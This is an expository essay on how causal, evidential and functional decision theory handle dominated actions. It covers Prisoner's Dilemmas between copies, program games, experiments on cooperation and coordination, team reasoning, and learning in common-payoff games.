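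Buying neither box is strictly dominated by tossing a fair coin to decide which box to buy, which gains an average of 50 cents in the first two columns and $2 in the third. If the seller couldn't predict the coin, tossing it would be the buyer's best choice. Without such a coin, the buyer can avoid an expected loss only by taking the dominated action.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer, a causal decision theorist, knows that without the cancellation they will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so they pay the 20 cents. Refusing both offers would have cost nothing, whatever the seller had predicted. The buyer therefore follows a strictly dominated plan, although each step was the best choice according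 to causal decision theory.

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A causal decision theorist will still buy, because an even chance of $2.10 is worth more than $1, and the seller will make 5.5 cents per sale on average. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

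The buyer could toss a coin, but under causal decision theory, this is never strictly better than choosing a box directly. The seller can also discourage coin tosses by watching for one and emptying both boxes if she sees it. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so the buyer goes back to choosing a box predictably.

A causal decision theorist could instead accept the result. On Tuesday the contents of the boxes are fixed, and on Monday the buyer can't commit to refusing on Tuesday, so on each day the buyer makes the best of a bad situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer blame the purchase on Tuesday, which follows directly from holding the seller's prediction fixed. They agree that the payment on Monday isn't the real problem, and even an evidential decision theorist would pay then if it expected to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday.

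### Evidence and symmetry

Evidential decision theory avoids these losses because it uses the probabilities the agent will have once it knows what it has done. An agent that cooperates with a near-perfect copy expects about 3 and gets about 3 on average.

The main objection to evidential decision theory is that it seems to recommend actions merely because they would be good news. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a gene caused both a desire to smoke and a lung disease. Smokers would have the disease more often, but giving up smoking wouldn't prevent it. The theory seems to imply that people who enjoy smoking should abstain anyway.

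One reply is that people can notice their desire to smoke before they decide. The desire is already evidence that they may have the gene, and smoking adds no more. This reply doesn't remove the tie between copies, because an agent can know all its desires without knowing how its deliberation will end, and the copy's action depends on how that same deliberation ends.

Douglas Hofstadter made a related argument for cooperation in 1983, based on what he called *superrationality*. He argued that agents who know they are all equally rational can expect to reach the same answer to a symmetrical problem, so they should compare only the outcomes in which everyone does the same. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 3 and mutual defection gives each a payoff of 1, so they should cooperate.

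Superrational agents may also choose the same mixed strategy. If both independently cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest when both cooperate for certain. But if the payoff for defecting alone were 8 instead of 5, each would expect 1 + 6*p* − 4*p*², which is highest at *p* = 3/4. Each would then expect 3.25, more than the 3 from certain cooperation, so a superrational agent may play a dominated action often, but not always.

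Causal decision theorists can accept that rational agents will reach the same answer, and say that the answer is to defect. Symmetry guarantees that the agents choose the same action, but not which one. Hofstadter's reasoning further assumes that an agent may choose between the matching outcomes as if choosing for everyone. It also requires the agents to know what counts as "the same action", which is partly why Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, restrict their main model to symmetrical games.

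### Choosing a policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose *functional decision theory*, which treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that may run in several places. As Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an agent that follows the theory considers what would happen if the theory recommended an action in its situation, rather than what would happen if it took that action. The agent cooperates with its copy because the copy would also cooperate if the theory recommended it. An agent who enjoys smoking smokes because the smoker's genes wouldn't depend on what the theory recommended.

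Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An agent that can see the million has nothing more to learn about it, so causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes. A functional decision theorist takes only the box with the million. This choice makes sense as part of a plan, because with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that plans to take one box whatever it sees expects $990,000, while an agent that plans to take both expects $11,000. *Updateless* theories generalize this idea by having the agent pick the plan that looked best before it received its information, and keep to it.

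Schwarz calls some of these recommendations insane. In one case in a hundred, the agent that plans to take one box will see that the million is missing and will still leave the $1,000 behind. It doesn't help this agent that others like it usually find a million. A defender can reply that the plan should be judged over all the situations it covers. Schwarz agrees that this may be the right test for an engineer designing an agent, but notes that the best design then depends on the environment. If somebody punished agents for using functional decision theory, the engineer would avoid it.

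Yudkowsky and Soares limit their comparison to problems in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, including what it would do in other circumstances. This excludes problems in which someone punishes agents for their theory alone. Schwarz gives another case, which doesn't involve punishment. A man who follows functional decision theory knows that having children would make him miserable, but he is glad to exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and also followed the theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably not exist. He therefore has children and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist in his place would have none and be happier.

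A technical problem may be more serious. Whether functional decision theory recommends an action is a mathematical fact, so at most one of the agent's suppositions about what it recommends can be true. The others are like supposing that 7 is even. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would happen if it were true. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes the action, which is at least possible.

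Schwarz would prefer to change what agents care about. If each copy cares as much about the other's payoff as about its own, cooperating becomes the strictly dominant action, and causal decision theory recommends it. But this changes the game, so it doesn't settle what purely selfish copies should do.

### Programs that read each other

Copies' choices can be tied by more than evidence. In a *program game*, each agent submits a computer program that will choose its action, and each program can read the other's source code first. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Each values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 and a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000. If both give to their own towns, each gets 30,000. If one gives to its own town and the other gives to global warming, the first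 gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The simplest program that can sustain cooperation checks whether the other program is identical to itself. If it is, the program cooperates, and otherwise it defects. With the usual payoffs, the first agent gets:

| First agent's program | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against the copy-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
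| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy-checker | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Both agents submitting copy-checkers is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. In this small table, the copy-checker also weakly dominates always defecting.

The dominance argument for defecting fails here because the columns of the payoff matrix are now programs. Defecting is better than cooperating if the other agent's *action* is fixed, but fixing the other agent's *program* doesn't fix its action. To apply dominance, one therefore has to compare whole plans, each against every plan the other agent might have.

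If players may submit any program that finishes running, no program is dominated, even weakly. For any program P, there is another that cooperates with P and defects against everything else. Against that program, P gets at least 3, while every alternative gets at most 1. So even the program that always cooperates is the unique best response to some program. An opponent that cooperates with only one program may be a strange choice, but it still counts when checking for dominance, because dominance doesn't depend on which programs are likely.

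Copy-checking is fragile because two programs that always behave alike will still defect against each other if their code differs in a single character. A more flexible program could simulate the other program and copy its action, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe Oesterheld's simple solution, εGroundedFairBot. It cooperates immediately with 1% probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred steps on average, and both cooperate.

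Other programs can't gain by exploiting this one. A program that always defects has an expected payoff of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, because this one cooperates with it only 1% of the time. If a program cooperates with probability *c*, its expected payoff is 1.04 + 2.95*c* − 0.99*c*², which is highest at *c* = 1, where it equals 3. A program also can't be written to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same inputs in both.

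Program games don't guarantee cooperation, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. They avoid the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory because an agent's choice of program affects how the other program behaves, so a causal decision theorist can submit a program that cooperates only with copies of itself. But the analysis doesn't explain how an agent should reason if it merely finds itself facing a copy. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that some common learning algorithms behave more like causal decision theorists in such situations, while others learn to behave like evidential ones.

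### What people do

If people defect because it is better whatever the other player does, learning the other player's choice should not change their own. Shafir and Tversky (1992) tested this in *Thinking through uncertainty*. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, participants played a set of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, each against a different opponent. In some games, they learned that they had been randomly selected for a bonus group and could see the opponent's choice before making their own.

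*Understanding cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Pothos, Perry and colleagues, 2011) reports that participants defected 97% of the time when they knew that the opponent had defected, 84% when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. The opponent must have done one or the other, so a person who defects in both known cases and considers each case separately should also defect without knowing. Instead, cooperation rose to 37%, well above its rate in either known case.

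The effect seems to be real, but its size varies. Pothos and colleagues ran a similar experiment with imaginary money and 113 students, some of whom played a card game with the same payoffs instead. On average, the students did not defect clearly less when the other move was unknown than when they knew the opponent had cooperated. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, had 72 students play 150 rounds for small payments against opponents who, unknown to the students, didn't exist. They found the same pattern as Shafir and Tversky, but with smaller differences:

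| Share of choices that were defection | Opponent known to defect | Opponent known to cooperate | Opponent's choice unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% |
| Xin and colleagues | 80.1% | 69.9% | 64.1% |

One explanation is that people act as if their own choice could influence another player's choice that they don't yet know. Daley and Sadowski model this formally as *magical thinking*. Each player has a number *α* between 0 and 1, and acts as if the opponent will match its action with probability *α* and choose independently otherwise. *α* is the same quantity as *s* + *t* − 1, the strength of the tie, except that here the player only imagines the tie.

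Suppose a player thinks that an opponent who chooses independently defects with probability *P*. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating beats defecting by

2*α* − (1 − *α*)(2 − *P*).

The first term is what the player thinks it gains by turning mutual defection into mutual cooperation. The second is what it gives up by not defecting against an independent opponent. The player therefore cooperates if *α* exceeds the cutoff (2 − *P*)/(4 − *P*), which lies between 1/3 and 1/2. In equilibrium, *P* must equal the share of players whose *α* is below the cutoff. If the values of *α* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cutoff is about 0.44, so 44% of players defect and 56% cooperate. If low values are more common, so that the share of players below any *α* is √*α*, about 36% cooperate.

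The model explains why cooperation falls when players learn the opponent's choice. Nobody thinks they can influence a choice they know has already been made, so the matching term disappears and defecting is better. This is an advantage over explanations based on returning favours, which would predict more cooperation with an opponent known to have cooperated. But the model doesn't explain why 16% of choices were cooperative when the opponent was known to have cooperated, so some participants must have had other motives.

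Daley and Sadowski also show that one can infer a player's *α* from the Prisoner's Dilemmas in which that player cooperates, then use it to predict choices in other games. For example, groups that cooperate more in Prisoner's Dilemmas should also be better at coordinating on the outcome everyone prefers in games like Hi-lo.

Shafir and Tversky stress a simpler explanation, that people who don't know the opponent's choice often fail to think through each possibility. The card game gives this some support. Pothos and colleagues compared defection when the other move was unknown with the average of the two known cases, and found that it fell by a similar amount in both versions of the game, even though a deck of cards shares no reasoning with the player and can't be grateful for cooperation. Xin and colleagues used response times to separate the students' initial leanings from their later deliberation.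 The students leaned towards cooperation about equally when the opponent had cooperated and when the choice was unknown, but their deliberation favoured defecting less strongly when it was unknown. Either magical thinking or a failure to think through the possibilities could produce that result.

Daley and Sadowski treat magical thinking as a mistake, but they note that an evidential decision theorist who expects others to be similar would behave the same way in these games. So we can't tell from choices alone whether someone who cooperates imagines influencing the opponent or treats their own choice as evidence of what similar people will do.

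## What changes when all agents share one payoff

Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma helps the agent who defects and hurts the other. With common payoffs this conflict can't arise, because anything that raises one agent's payoff raises everyone's. So a strictly dominated action is bad for the whole group. To prove this, let *u*(*a*, *c*) be the shared payoff when one agent takes action *a* and the others do *c*, and suppose that a strategy *σ* strictly dominates *a*.

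1. Take any joint outcome in which the agent takes *a* while the others do *c*.
2. By dominance, *u*(*σ*, *c*) > *u*(*a*, *c*). The left side is an average over the actions that *σ* may pick, so at least one of them, *b*, has *u*(*b*, *c*) > *u*(*a*, *c*).
3. If the agent takes *b* instead, everyone gets more. The original outcome was therefore not the best one.

No best joint outcome contains a strictly dominated action, so a team can rule such actions out and still reach its highest payoff. If another action beats *a* by at least *m* whatever the other agents do, every outcome that contains *a* falls at least *m* short of the best. The game left after elimination still has common payoffs, so the same holds for each later round.

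The result also follows from an older one. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner with pointing out in 1972 that a best joint strategy is always a Nash equilibrium. Since no Nash equilibrium uses a strictly dominated action, no best joint strategy does either.

### Replacing one agent's action at a time

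In the following game, two agents each choose High, Low or Idle. Each cell needs only one number, because both agents receive it:

| | High | Low | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Idle | 4 | 0 | 3 |

High beats Idle by 6 if the other agent picks High and by 1 otherwise, so High strictly dominates Idle with a margin of 1. If both agents idle, each gets 3. If one switches to High, both get 4, and if the other then switches too, both get 10.

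Each step had to raise the shared payoff, because one agent switched to a dominating action while the other's action stayed the same, and both agents receive the gain. If *k* agents in a larger team take dominated actions, replacing those actions with dominating ones, one at a time, raises everyone's payoff by at least the sum of the *k* margins. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two steps lower each agent's payoff from 3 to 1, because each switch helps the agent that makes it but hurts the other.

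### When the agents' choices are tied

Two copies that are certain to act alike can reach only the outcomes on the table's diagonal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this can give them a reason to take the dominated action. In this game it doesn't, because the chain of replacements leads from one diagonal outcome to another. Idle-Idle gives 3 and High-High gives 10, so causal and evidential decision theorists both reject Idle.

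High is still better than Idle when the tie between the agents' actions is imperfect. Suppose the other agent matches the first agent's action with probability *α* and otherwise chooses independently. High then beats Idle by 7*α* + (1 − *α*)*d*, where *d* is the gain against an independent agent. Since *d* is at least 1, this difference is positive for every *α*.

This argument needs the action to be dominated for every tied agent. Suppose Row and Column each choose A or B, with these common payoffs:

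| | Column picks A | Column picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks A | 5 | 0 |
| Row picks B | 6 | 1 |

B dominates A for Row, but A dominates B for Column. If both agents start at A, the payoff rises from 5 to 6 when Row switches to B, then falls to 1 when Column also switches. If the agents must choose the same action, they do best by both picking A, although A is dominated for Row. If they know which of them is Row, they can agree on B for Row and A for Column, which gives 6.

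The two agents must also tend to choose the same action. If picking Idle were evidence that the other agent had picked High, and picking High were evidence that the other had picked Low, an agent reasoning evidentially would value Idle at 4 and High at only 1.

When the dominating alternative is a mixed strategy *σ*, the chain still works if the agents randomise independently. Suppose all the tied agents play *a* with probability *p*, and *σ* dominates *a* with margin *m* for each of them. If the agents switch one at a time to playing *σ* whenever they would have played *a*, each switch raises the expected payoff by at least *pm*, because each agent's draw is independent of what the others do. The best strategy for them to share therefore puts zero probability on *a*.

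Copies of a program may not be able to randomise independently. If they start from the same random seed, their "coins" always land the same way. That can make a dominated action the best one available:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| c | 4 | 10 | 0 |

A fair coin toss between b and c gives an expected payoff of 4 against a and 5 against b or c. Action a gives 3 against a and 4 against b or c, so the coin toss strictly dominates it by 1 in each case. Two agents who both play a get 3. If one switches to the coin toss, they get 4, and if both switch and use separate coins, they get 5. But two copies with the same coin always choose the same action, so if they toss it, they end up at b-b or c-c and get 0. Their best outcome is a-a, which gives 3.

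The dominance comparison held the other agent's action fixed however the coin landed, but when the agents share a coin, that action depends on the coin too. The theorem about best joint outcomes still holds, since the best outcome is for one copy to pick b and the other c, for a payoff of 10, but these copies have no way to reach it.

### The Hi-lo problem

Once the agents in the first game cross out Idle, they are left with a version of Hi-lo. Neither remaining action is dominated, and Low-Low is a Nash equilibrium, although it gives each agent half of what High-High would.

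*Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) illustrates games with a shared payoff using a burning building. Two children are trapped in one room and a third in another. Two neighbours have entered from different sides. They save two children if both go to the first room, one if both go to the second, and none if they go to different rooms.

Almost everybody would go to the first room, but it is surprisingly hard to derive this from the usual assumptions of game theory. Each neighbour has a reason to go there only if the other is likely to, and the other's reason depends in the same way on the first neighbour. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, go through several ways to break the circle and reject them:

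- High stands out, because it offers the most. But noticing this is a reason to pick High only if the other agent will act on it.
- An agent with no information might treat the other's two actions as equally likely. In the game above, High then has an expected payoff of 5.5 and Low has 3. But if this were a sound argument, the other agent would use it too and pick High for certain, which contradicts the assumption that its actions are equally likely.
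- Each agent might care about the other's payoff as well as its own. This changes nothing, because any weighted average of two equal numbers is that same number.

The objection to equal probabilities shows that two agents can't both rely on the argument and know that they do. The objection matters less for an agent that is unsure what the other will do. If the other picks High with probability *p*, High gives 1 + 9*p* and Low gives 5 − 4*p*, so High is better whenever *p* is above 4/13, or about 31%. Agents that can talk can coordinate more easily by telling each other what they will do, because with common payoffs neither gains by misleading the other.

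### Team reasoning

In theories of *team reasoning*, each agent asks what the group wants and what its own part in achieving that is, instead of asking what it wants for itself and how to get it, given what it expects from the others. High-High is the best outcome for the pair, so each agent's part is to pick High. The agent doesn't need to predict the other's action to work this out.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the two best-known versions. For Bacharach, whether someone thinks as a member of a group is a matter of psychology and not a choice. An agent that does so allows for the chance that others don't. Suppose each of two agents reasons as a team member with probability *ω*, and otherwise picks Low. If team reasoners pick High, the expected payoff is

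10*ω*² + 2*ω*(1 − *ω*) + 5(1 − *ω*)² = 13*ω*² − 8*ω* + 5.

If they pick Low, the payoff is always 5, so the team should aim for High only if *ω* is above 8/13, or about 62%. In Sugden's version, people reason as a team only when they have some assurance that the others will too.

In both versions, an agent asks how the other agent thinks rather than what it will do. Critics object to this change because team reasoning gives up the principle that agents choose what is best for themselves given their own preferences, as Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014) put it in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*. This objection seems less serious when payoffs are common, because the team's payoff is also each agent's own. But an agent still needs a reason to think as part of a team. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can derive this reason from the agent's own goals, and suggest looking for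 it in morality instead.

Team reasoning also gives no answer when several joint outcomes tie for best. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) discusses a game in which two people choose from three 10s and one 9, and each win the value of the item if they pick the same one. Nothing distinguishes the 10s, so two people who each aim for a 10 match a third of the time and average 3.33. If both pick the 9, each gets 9. In experiments reported in *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010), the 9 was the most common choice.

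### What people do in Hi-lo games

Pulford and colleagues report that more than 96% of players coordinate on the better outcome in Hi-lo. This is weak evidence for team reasoning, because rival theories also predict that people will pick High. In *cognitive hierarchy* theories, some players choose at random, others choose the best response to random players, and others respond to those. Pulford and colleagues favour *strong Stackelberg reasoning*, in which players act as though the other player could foresee their choice and would choose the best response to it.

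Bardsley and Ule used a game in which team reasoning and best responses to random play lead to different choices. Two people each picked a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers matched, both won that amount. Otherwise, both lost the larger number. They do best together if both pick 10. Against somebody who picks at random, picking 10 loses 8 on average, while the best choices, 2 and 3, lose 5.2.

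Of 44 subjects in Amsterdam, 64% picked 10 and only 7% picked 2 or 3. Each subject also played a round in which a computer chose the partner's number at random. Only 14% picked 10 in that round, so most subjects weren't simply attracted to the largest number. They also responded poorly to random play, since their most common choice was 1.

To make team reasoning harder, Bardsley and Ule then changed which match paid the most, so that subjects had to work it out, in one version by solving 8!/7!. Between 46% and 50% still made the team choice. Subjects also played a round in which a computer set their partner's number to the team choice. Of the 35 who picked a different number in that round, 26 had picked a lower one with a human partner, perhaps because they expected mistakes.

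The wider evidence is mixed. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues designed two experiments to separate team reasoning from cognitive hierarchy theory. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008), between 53% and 86% of 81 players chose the team's best action in each of five abstract games. The players didn't share a common payoff, and a player who expected the other to choose that action could have earned more by choosing a different one. The results therefore suggest that team reasoning extends beyond games with common payoffs, but they aren't evidence about Hi-lo.

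### Reaching the best outcome by changing one action at a time

Agents that never reason as a team can also escape from Low-Low if they have time to practise. The researcher Jessica Taylor has described a procedure for any finite game with common payoffs in which each agent adjusts only its own action. The agents play many practice rounds:

1. In the first round, every agent picks an action at random.
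2. In each later round, a random number that all the agents can see selects one of them. The others repeat their last action.
3. The selected agent looks at the last payoff, *u*. With probability exp(−*λ*(*u* − *u*min)), it draws a new action at random from its full list, which may turn out to be the old one. Otherwise it too repeats its last action.

Here *u*min is the lowest possible payoff, and *λ* is a positive number that all the agents use. The worse the last payoff was, the more likely the selected agent is to try something new.

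The agents don't get stuck at Low-Low, even though any change by one agent lowers the payoff, because the selected agent doesn't check whether a change would help before making it. It sometimes leaves Low-Low, and the lower payoff that follows makes further changes likely. The agents leave High-High much more rarely because its payoff is higher.

In the long run, the share of rounds the agents spend at a joint outcome *s* is proportional to exp(*λu*(*s*)). This is the formula from the standard model of noisy choice, applied to joint outcomes instead of one agent's actions. Suppose there are *n* agents with *k* actions each, and let *s* and *t* be two outcomes that differ in one agent's action. Agents at *s* move to *t* in the next round with probability exp(−*λ*(*u*(*s*) − *u*min))/(*nk*). Multiplying this by exp(*λu*(*s*)) gives exp(*λu*min)/(*nk*), which is the same for every outcome. The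 flow from *s* to *t* therefore equals the flow from *t* to *s*, so once the shares follow the formula, they stay there. Because the agents can get from any outcome to any other and sometimes stay where they are, they approach these shares from any starting point.

A large *λ* gives almost all the weight to the best outcomes, so the average payoff can come as close to the maximum as the agents like. The cost is time. In the game with High, Low and Idle, the results are:

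| *λ* | Long-run share of High-High | Long-run average payoff | Average wait before leaving Low-Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8.75 | 18 rounds |
| 1 | 98.7% | 9.93 | 223 rounds |
| 2 | 99.99% | 9.9997 | 33,000 rounds |

Even after leaving Low-Low, the agents reach High-High before returning to Low-Low only 45% of the time. The dominated action also doesn't disappear completely, because the agents keep exploring. With *λ* = 1, at least one agent idles in about 0.6% of rounds in the long run.

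Larger teams need more patience. To guarantee an average within *ε* of the best payoff, Taylor's proof sets

*λ* = [*n* log *k* + log((*u*₁ − *u*min)/*ε*)] / (*u*₁ − *u*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the highest and second-highest payoffs. For *ε* = 0.1 in this game, *λ* is about 1.36, and the agents wait 1,350 rounds on average before leaving Low-Low. Since *λ* grows in proportion to the number of agents, such waits can grow exponentially with it. A planner who knew the payoffs could find High-High by reading nine cells. The procedure is mainly interesting because it shows that agents can find a near-best outcome without a planner, and without anybody comparing joint outcomes.

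### Teams in which everyone uses the same strategy

The number of joint outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents, so large teams often can't search them all. A common shortcut in machine learning is to give all the agents the same strategy and improve it in small steps. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interchangeable agents share a payoff, and no small change to their common strategy raises the payoff, then the strategy is a Nash equilibrium. This means no agent could raise the payoff by changing its own strategy alone, even by a lot.

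The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the original strategy is a local optimum, but one agent could gain *g* by switching to some action *x*. If all *n* agents move a tiny probability *ε* to *x*, the chance that exactly one agent's action changes is roughly proportional to *nε*, and such a change adds *g* to the payoff on average. The chance that two or more actions change is proportional to *ε*², which is far smaller when *ε* is small enough. The common change therefore raises the payoff, so the original strategy was not a local optimum.

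A team that improves its common strategy until no small change helps will therefore have dropped Idle, even if nobody checked whether Idle is dominated. This result requires the agents to randomise independently, as the chain of replacements does.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. If each agent picks High with probability *p* and Low otherwise, their expected payoff is 13*p*² − 8*p* + 5, which is lowest at *p* = 4/13. A team that improves in small steps reaches High-High if it starts above this point and Low-Low if it starts below. At Low-Low, neither agent can improve the result alone.

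Sometimes even the best common strategy is worse than what the team could achieve if its members used different strategies. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, two identical self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best common strategy is for each taxi to toss its own fair coin, which gives 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because either choice averages 1.5 when the other taxi tosses a coin.

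This equilibrium is fragile, because if one taxi starts to favour home even slightly, the other strictly prefers work. Emmons and colleagues show that, apart from certain special cases, a best common strategy that involves randomising does not survive small, differing changes by several agents. They generated random symmetric games with two to five agents and two to five actions, and found that the best common strategy was unstable in 36% to 60% of them, depending on the size of the game. In games whose highest payoffs all required the agents to match, it was always stable.

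Agents can also do better by all choosing the same action than by trying and failing to reach a better joint outcome. In another example, ten robots each choose a, b or c. They get 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and 0 otherwise. If the robots randomise independently between b and c, their best strategy is to choose b with probability 0.1, but even then exactly one robot chooses b only 39% of the time. The robots should all choose a unless the higher reward is more than about 2.58. Action a isn't dominated here, unlike in the game with the shared coin, but the robots face a similar obstacle because the best joint outcome requires one of them to act differently from the rest.

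Starting the search from several random points reduces the risk of ending at a poor equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues tested a standard local search method and the replicator dynamic, comparing each run with the best strategy found in 20 runs on the same game. A single run matched that strategy between 24% and 93% of the time, depending on the game. With ten runs, at least one matched it at least 87% of the time.

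## What changes when payoffs differ

In a team, replacing strictly dominated actions one at a time raises everyone's payoff at every step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each switch to defecting helps the agent that makes it but costs the other agent more:

| | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The first agent switches to defecting | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The second agent switches too | 1 | 1 | 2 |

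The first agent gains 2 from its own switch and then loses 4 from the other's. The second agent loses 3 and then gains 1.

When payoffs differ, the proof for teams fails at its last step. Dominance gives *u*ᵢ(*σ*, *c*) > *u*ᵢ(*a*, *c*) for every *c*, where *u*ᵢ is the payoff of the agent that switches. If payoffs are common, the same inequality holds for every agent, but if they differ, the other agents may gain or lose from the switch. An outcome that every agent prefers can therefore require dominated actions, as mutual cooperation does here.

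Apt describes a Prisoner's Dilemma for any number of agents. Suppose each of ten agents gets 1 for every other agent that cooperates, plus 2 if it defects. Everyone gets 9 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect. But whatever the others do, an agent gets 2 more by defecting, and each of the other nine gets 1 less.

Dominance alone doesn't even reveal whether the agents would be better off cooperating. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, call two games strategically equivalent if they differ only by amounts added to each agent's payoff that depend on the other agent's action and not on its own. These amounts cancel out when an agent compares its own actions, so they change neither the best responses nor the equilibria. For example, take 3 away from each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the other cooperates:

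| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting still beats cooperating by 2 or by 1, depending on what the other agent does. But mutual defection is now Pareto optimal and better for both agents than mutual cooperation.

### Giving weight to the other agent's payoff

Games in which agents care about each other to some degree fall between the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game with common payoffs. Suppose each agent gives weight *w* to the other's original payoff and 1 − *w* to its own. If the other agent cooperates, defecting raises the agent's own payoff by 2 and lowers the other's by 3, so the weighted gain is 2(1 − *w*) − 3*w* = 2 − 5*w*. If the other agent defects, defecting raises the agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 4, so the weighted gain is (1 − *w*) − 4*w* = 1 − 5*w*.

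| Weight on the other's payoff | Gain from defecting if the other cooperates | Gain from defecting if the other defects | Dominant action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Defect |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Defect |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | None |
| 0.45 | −0.25 | −1.25 | Cooperate |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Cooperate |

Defecting is strictly dominant when *w* is below 0.2, and cooperating is strictly dominant when *w* is above 0.4. Between these values, each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. The game then has two equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, and a third in which each cooperates with probability 5*w* − 1, which rises from 0 to 1 over this range.

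At *w* = 0.5, both agents value each outcome at the average of the two original payoffs, so they have common payoffs: 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. Cooperating becomes dominant at a lower *w*, while the agents' payoffs still differ.

Even common payoffs don't always favour mutual cooperation. If a lone defector got 8 instead of 5, the average payoff would be 4 when one agent defects and 3 when neither does. The agents would then do best if exactly one defected, and neither action would be dominant at *w* = 0.5.

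The weights also require a common unit for the two agents' payoffs, such as money that both value equally. Multiplying Column's payoffs by ten doesn't change Column's preferences, but it makes Column's loss from Row's defection look ten times as large. The weight above which cooperating is dominant for Row would then fall from 0.4 to about 0.06.

Agents with nearly the same interests can still end up with a very poor outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld's example is the Traveler's Dilemma, where each agent's payoff is the lower of two chosen qualities plus a bonus of at most 4. If qualities could go up to 1,000, the agents could get 1,002 each, and their payoffs would never differ by more than 4. Repeated elimination would still lead them to choose 0 and get 2 each. Caring about each other helps here too, but less decisively. When *w* is between 0.25 and 0.5, matching at any quality is an equilibrium,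 including the highest, so the agents face a problem like Hi-lo.

### How much of its own payoff an agent can keep

Selfish agents can get the same effect by contract. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study agreements in which each agent keeps a share *s* of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. With two agents, this gives the same payoffs as the weights above, with *s* = 1 − *w*. The *symmetrical self-interest level* of a game is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperating is still dominant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here it is 0.6, which corresponds to *w* = 0.4. At exactly 0.6, defecting and cooperating tie if the other agent cooperates, so the agents have to keep slightly less for defecting to be strictly dominated.

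Suppose each agent keeps 55% of its payoff and gives the rest to the other. A lone defector then gets 2.75 and the agent that cooperated gets 2.25, so cooperating is better whether the other agent cooperates (3 instead of 2.75) or defects (2.25 instead of 1). If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each agent still has 3. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, signing weakly dominates refusing, since it leads to 3 instead of 1 if the other signs and changes nothing otherwise. The agents need a currency that both value equally and a way to make the contract binding, but they don't have to care about each other.

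The level is 0.75 in the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, where a lone defector gets 4. In this version, defecting raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, whatever the other does. The two thresholds therefore coincide at *w* = 0.25, and one action is dominant at every other value of *w*.

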